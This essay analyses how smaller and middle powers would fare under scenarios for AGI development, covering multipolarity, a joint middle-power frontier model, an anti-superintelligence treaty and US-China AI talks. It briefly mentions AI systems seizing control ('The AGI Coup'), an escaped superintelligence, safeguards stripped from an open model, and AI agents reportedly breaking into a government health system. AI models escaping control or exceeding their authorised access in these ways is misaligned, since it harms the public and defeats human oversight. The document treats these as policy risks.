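In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight possible worlds. They read the existing research, drafted scenarios, discussed them with 26 AI researchers and foreign policy thinkers, and revised them. They assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world. They chose outcomes for their impact, even if they were unlikely, so the number of scenarios that end badly does not indicate how likely a bad ending is.

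In half of the scenarios one actor leads the development of AGI, and in the other half several actors are close together. Each half has four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something stops its development. Pavel and colleagues wrote for American policymakers, so they judge the outcomes by their effect on American power. They mention that the United States and its adversaries could both gain power over the rest of the world, which might be the outcome that matters most for Brazil or Indonesia, but they give it no scenario of its own because one side usually gains more.

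The table looks at the eight scenarios from the position of smaller states. The report leaves some of these consequences implicit.

| Scenario | Who has AGI | Consequences for smaller states |
|---|---|---|
| **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads** | Several countries, with the United States and its allies ahead | Allies share the gains and help set the rules, while the coalition denies chips to its adversaries |
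| **Cold War 2** | The United States and China, about equally | Both offer investment and try to lock other countries into their AI, and war could break out near Taiwan |
| **The Wild Frontier** | Almost anyone who wants it | They can have their own AGI, but so can criminals and extremists |
| **The Corked Bottle** | Nobody officially | A treaty slows AGI down, but the United States and China secretly evade it |
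| **The New '90s** | The United States | Washington decides who gets access and who shares the benefits |
| **Authoritarian Advantage** | China | Governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East get investment, computing power and surveillance tools |
| **The AGI Coup** | AI systems that nobody controls | They lose control of their future, as the great powers do |
| **Mushroom Cloud Computing** | Nobody, because China takes drastic action to stop falling behind | A war could spread, and Taiwan is the likeliest place for it to start |

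Two of these scenarios count as successes for the United States but would be very different for its allies. In the coalition scenario, the United States doesn't control the whole chip supply chain, so it needs its allies' help to keep chips from its adversaries and has to treat them as partners. In The New '90s, it needs other countries much less. They are more than a year behind it in building AGI and several years behind in using it, and have to accept whatever access they get.

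A country's government and its people may also want different outcomes. A ruler who fears a revolution might welcome the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, in which AI identifies dissidents with almost perfect accuracy, but the dissidents would probably prefer to live in a poorer country without that technology.

### Five scenarios from Europe

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios based on desk research, expert advice and earlier scenario projects. The researchers developed them through morphological analysis, which means listing the main uncertainties and looking for combinations of answers that fit together. They arranged the scenarios by how fast AI improves and how few actors control the best systems. Each scenario starts in mid-2025 and can end in more than one way.

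In **The Plateau**, the slow scenario, developers run out of good training data, investors lose interest, and small, cheap models become more important than large ones. In the ending called A Bright Winter, people run models in their own languages on ordinary phones and laptops, and most have time to adapt. This is about the best outcome a country like Peru could hope for. But the scenario assumes that progress flattens by late 2026, and in April of that year the best models made unusually large jumps in hacking ability.

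The other ending, Decentralised Mayhem, shows how the same openness could cause harm. An American company publishes a powerful model with safeguards that are supposed to be hard to remove, but a research collective soon removes them. Hackers then overwhelm small companies and local governments, which pay AI companies for protection.

In **Big AI**, three American companies control about 85% of the world market for advanced AI by mid-2027. Europe builds data centres as powerful as the largest American ones, but its AI stays 12 to 18 months behind. In the ending called Silicon Blackmail, the EU tries to tighten its data protection rules and the companies threaten to leave. The EU gives in because European businesses depend on them too much. The companies then use the same threat against several American states.

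The suspension of Claude Fable 5 suggests that Özcan and colleagues may have been wrong to worry about blackmail by AI companies rather than by the American government. The government ordered the suspension, and Anthropic lost business because of it. A company that leaves Europe gives up a large market, so its threat to leave is less believable than a threat from a government that would lose little. But the companies in the scenario want something specific, which Europe can at least negotiate over.

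**Diplomacy** begins with an AI incident that frightens governments into cooperating. The United States and Britain take the lead, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides much of the technical expertise. A middle power can therefore gain influence by being good at testing other countries' AI, which costs far less than building its own. The scenario leads either to a licensing system that makes AI safe but lets a few companies dominate the market, or to a pause that becomes unstable as trust between the great powers breaks down. The remaining two scenarios cover geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff in which AI improves itself.

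Pavel and colleagues consider the degree of centralisation perhaps the most crucial factor. For a small state, it seems to matter less than whether defenders can keep up with attackers. Many actors have AI in A Bright Winter, The Wild Frontier and Decentralised Mayhem, but A Bright Winter is the only one of these scenarios in which it is hard to do much damage with it. A small state in The Wild Frontier has the same AGI as the United States, but much less money to deal with several attacks at once.

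### Several powers

The greatest benefit Davidson lists for having several powers is that the world has no single point of failure. If only one state has superintelligence and a tyrant takes over that state, nobody is left to resist. Suppose each leading power has a 30% chance of becoming a tyranny that would dominate others if it could. With one power, that is also the chance that the world ends up under a tyrant. With three powers, if their risks are independent, the chance that all of them become tyrannies is 0.3³, or about 3%.

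Trailing countries would also have more room to bargain, because they could choose between rival suppliers. In July 1956 the United States and Britain withdrew their offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and the Soviet Union later financed it. A country that loses access to American AI might turn to China in the same way.

A country's bargaining power would be greatest before it committed itself to one superpower's AI. In Cold War 2, both superpowers try to lock other countries into their own systems. Once a country's tax office and hospitals run on Chinese systems, an American offer has to cover the cost of replacing them, and the country's threat to switch becomes less believable every year.

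The first danger for smaller countries is war. Egypt responded to the loss of Western money by nationalising the Suez Canal, and Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt that autumn. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but millions of people died in Korea and Vietnam, where they backed opposing sides. Smaller countries would have reason to worry about a second cold war even if nuclear deterrence kept the major powers from fighting each other.

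Extra projects protect against tyranny but not against loss of control, because one escaped superintelligence might be enough to kill everyone. If each of three independent projects has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Rivals also hurry, and if competition makes them careless and raises each project's risk to 15%, the combined risk is about 39%.

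These figures would matter less if the two remaining AIs could contain the third. That depends on whether weapons favour attackers, the last drawback Davidson lists. If a superintelligence can design a disease much faster than others can produce a vaccine, the safety of a world with several powers depends on the most reckless one. If defence is easier, the others can stop that power or recover from what it does.

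Weapons that favour attackers would also make it harder for a world with several powers to last. In The New '90s, AI is better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the American government decides to take control of AI development and keep it from spreading. A country that wants a world with several powers should therefore want good defences too, and it might gain more by helping to develop them than by trying to build up another great power.

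### A frontier model built by middle powers

Middle powers might also become a third supplier. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht considers whether they should build their own frontier model after the Fable 5 suspension. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make a detailed proposal in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo hosted by Oxford University's AI governance initiative. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of its 29 authors. The memo calls the potential members "bridge powers", meaning countries with substantial AI talent and resources that can't reach the frontier alone.

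Countries would share the cost of training because it doesn't depend on how many people use the model. If ten countries each trained their own, they would pay ten times for roughly the same thing. Each country could pay to run the model for its own users, since that cost depends on how many there are.

Individual countries would find it hard to keep up. The Blueprint projects these costs:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
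|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

These figures cover one training run and one cluster. A serious competitor also has to pay for experiments, staff and the next model.

Abecassis and colleagues expect five European "Gigafactories" to have at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, or half a million altogether. Even if each chip were as good as two H100s, they would provide less computing power than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. They might be enough to train one very good model, but probably not to stay at the frontier. The Blueprint accepts that members would have to invest much more to keep up.

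Talent is meant to make up for part of the difference. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But this includes people who left for California long ago and have well-paid jobs there. Many of the most cited papers are also old, and someone who wrote one isn't necessarily good at running a training project with 100,000 chips.

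The Blueprint also argues that money isn't the only thing that matters, because DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. But DeepSeek was still about eight months behind by CAISI's measure, and distillation may have helped it get that close. A joint model eight months behind would be no better than Chinese models that anyone can download.

The advantage of the partnership's own model would be that nobody outside the partnership could withdraw it or stop publishing new versions. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to prevent companies from releasing the weights of their most dangerous models, and note that Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids most military uses. A country could keep using a model it had already downloaded, but two years later it might have no newer model to switch to.

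The partnership would still need chips from American designers such as Nvidia. Washington could block their sale, but the data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. Those chips would become outdated over a few years, whereas a provider can cut off access to a hosted model in an afternoon. The members would have time to negotiate, and could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials in return.

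Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. The members would have to agree on who hosts the computers, who may use the model for military purposes, and who decides when it is safe to release. Leicht fears that some might give in to American pressure to leave. The Blueprint cites CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. But governments didn't need a new particle accelerator every year, and Airbus took decades to catch up with Boeing. Pavel and her co-authors interviewed experts, who were divided about a "CERN for AI".

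The project could be worth trying even if it would probably fail. Suppose it costs $100 billion over several years, which is about a third of 1% of the nearly $30 trillion that the European Union, Japan, Britain and Canada together produce in a year. If success would save them from losses equal to 5% of a year's output, a chance of success above about 7% would justify the cost. The $100 billion and the 5% are invented, and the members would have to compare the project with other uses of the money, such as hosting data centres in return for access.

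The benefits would go mainly to the members. Peru would get one more supplier, which might be less likely to threaten it than a superpower, but it would have no vote. Everyone would also face the danger of another competitor in the race. The Blueprint proposes that the partnership specialise in reliable AI, which would reduce that danger if the members kept to that specialism when they fell behind.

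### A middle-power treaty to prevent superintelligence

Amadori, Miotti and their co-authors think that no country should build superintelligence, and that middle powers should start organising to prevent it without waiting for the superpowers. They propose a treaty whose members would ban dangerous AI research at home and let each other verify the ban. Members would also put pressure on countries that continued such research, mainly by restricting trade. Each new member would increase the pressure on non-members, until even the United States and China had more to gain from joining than from staying out.

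This design suits countries that expect to lose a race to superintelligence. If nobody has superintelligence, nobody can use it to dominate them, and they can still use the AI that already exists. But the design makes sense only if superintelligence is very dangerous or very likely to end in domination. A government that expects AI to be an ordinary technology wouldn't start a trade war to prevent superintelligence.

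The coalition could be economically strong. By Davidson's rounded figures, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 25.5% of world output, slightly more than the United States. If South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands joined, the coalition would control most of the supply chain for advanced chips.

But most of the harm would fall on a few members. If ASML stopped selling machines to chipmakers that supply American companies, it would hurt the Dutch economy much more than the Portuguese one. Washington could also threaten to withdraw military protection from Japan or Taiwan. Each government would have an incentive to stay out and let others do the work, because a successful treaty would protect non-members too.

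An embargo on chip supplies would also hurt the United States more than China, which already can't buy ASML's best machines or most advanced American chips. If the embargo narrowed the American lead without stopping either side, it could make the race more dangerous. The coalition would need another way to put equal pressure on China, such as limiting its exports.

The members would have to act before the superpowers replaced the foreign parts of their supply chains. But governments might not be frightened enough to join before a serious accident, and by then the leader might already have all the chips it needed. If trade restrictions failed, the members would have to choose between giving up and using sabotage, which could lead to war with a nuclear power.

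### An agreement between the United States and China

The United States and China could slow the race by themselves, since nearly all frontier developers are in one of the two countries. They might limit the computing power each developer can use for training and let each other's inspectors count the chips in their large data centres. But a fixed limit becomes less effective as methods improve. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given model every year, after three years developers could stay within the limit and train a model that would have needed eight times the limit when it was set.

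The Corked Bottle shows what could happen if inspections are poor. After a large accident, the United States and China sign a treaty, but each keeps working on AGI because it suspects the other of cheating. Both watch for suspicious scientific breakthroughs or sudden economic growth. Progress is slower than in an open race, which is useful, but other countries can no longer see who is ahead or how well anyone is controlling their AI.

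Even an agreement that both superpowers kept would create a problem for everyone else. Suppose they stopped improving their AI for two years and Europe, 18 months behind, continued at its usual pace. Europe would overtake them before the pause ended. The superpowers would therefore want to restrict other countries too, probably by limiting their supply of chips. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an uncomfortable precedent. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the other members gave up the right to build any. In return, the five promised to help with civilian nuclear energy and to negotiate on disarmament, but more than fifty years later all five still have nuclear weapons.

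A slowdown could still help trailing countries. They would have more time to adopt existing AI, and an arms race would be less likely to drag them into a war. Which countries had to obey the limits, and who could change them later, would matter almost as much as the limits themselves.

#### The talks so far

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the next talks were due in November. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and AI that helps terrorists or other non-state groups get cyber and biological weapons.

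Bessent also said in a November speech that the two governments expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange could help both sides without requiring much trust, since better tests for deception don't make a rival's AI stronger. Tests for dangerous abilities are more sensitive, because a rival can learn from them which abilities to look for.

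The incident channel still needs a definition of an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such events. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on incidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

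When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could restrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the meeting.

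The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than President Biden and Xi's agreement of November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing every target to approving a long list of them in a few seconds, and neither country can easily check what the other's officers do.

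None of these agreements would slow AI down. OpenAI has warned that companies can't safely keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and others have proposed that the two countries slow down together, with verification, but neither government has announced a limit on its own developers. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations allow. He thinks China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a freeze that would leave it second.

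The Cold War gives reason for a little more optimism. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. A channel for emergencies can be a first step towards limits. But nine years would be a very long time in AI, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles, so neither side had to accept being far behind.

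#### Whether anyone else has a seat

Only the United States and China take part in the dialogue. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health system in 2026, yet nothing announced so far would require either country to warn Australia about a similar incident. American allies might hear about one through their intelligence services, but a country like Peru would probably learn about it from the news.

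China says it wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, and it describes the bilateral talks as a path towards AI that benefits everyone. A UN process would give every country a voice, but it would be slow, and any resulting treaty would achieve little if the United States refused to sign. Trump's position in Shenzhen makes a refusal likely for now. The American-led alliance that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed to the G7 would include some middle powers but leave out China and most poor countries.

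Middle powers could try to help with work the talks require, such as designing tests that both sides trust and finding ways to inspect data centres without revealing their secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models from both countries. A neutral country with good engineers could offer to host inspectors or run the incident channel, and might ask to receive the warnings in return.

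### What each arrangement offers those behind

| Arrangement | Main assumptions | What trailing actors get if they hold | What trailing actors face if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One dominant power** | It controls its AI, and its later governments stay benevolent | Peace between the great powers, and perhaps great wealth at the leader's discretion | Tyranny or extinction, with no rival left to help them |
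| **Several powers** | Defenders can keep up with attackers, and every power controls its AI | A choice of suppliers and room to bargain | A war that may reach their territory, or a disaster that any one of the powers could start |
| **A joint frontier model** | The members stay together, keep investing and can still buy chips | Members get AI that outsiders can't withdraw, and others get another supplier | Large costs, a model too far behind to matter, and one more competitor in the race |
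| **A middle-power treaty to prevent superintelligence** | Enough countries join while their trade and chokepoints still matter | Nobody gets superintelligence, and they keep their independence | A trade war with a superpower that may also protect them, and possibly a closer race |
| **A US-Chinese slowdown** | Each side can detect cheating, and neither uses the limits to hold others back | More time to adopt AI and prepare for better systems | A secret race, or two superpowers that keep everyone else behind |
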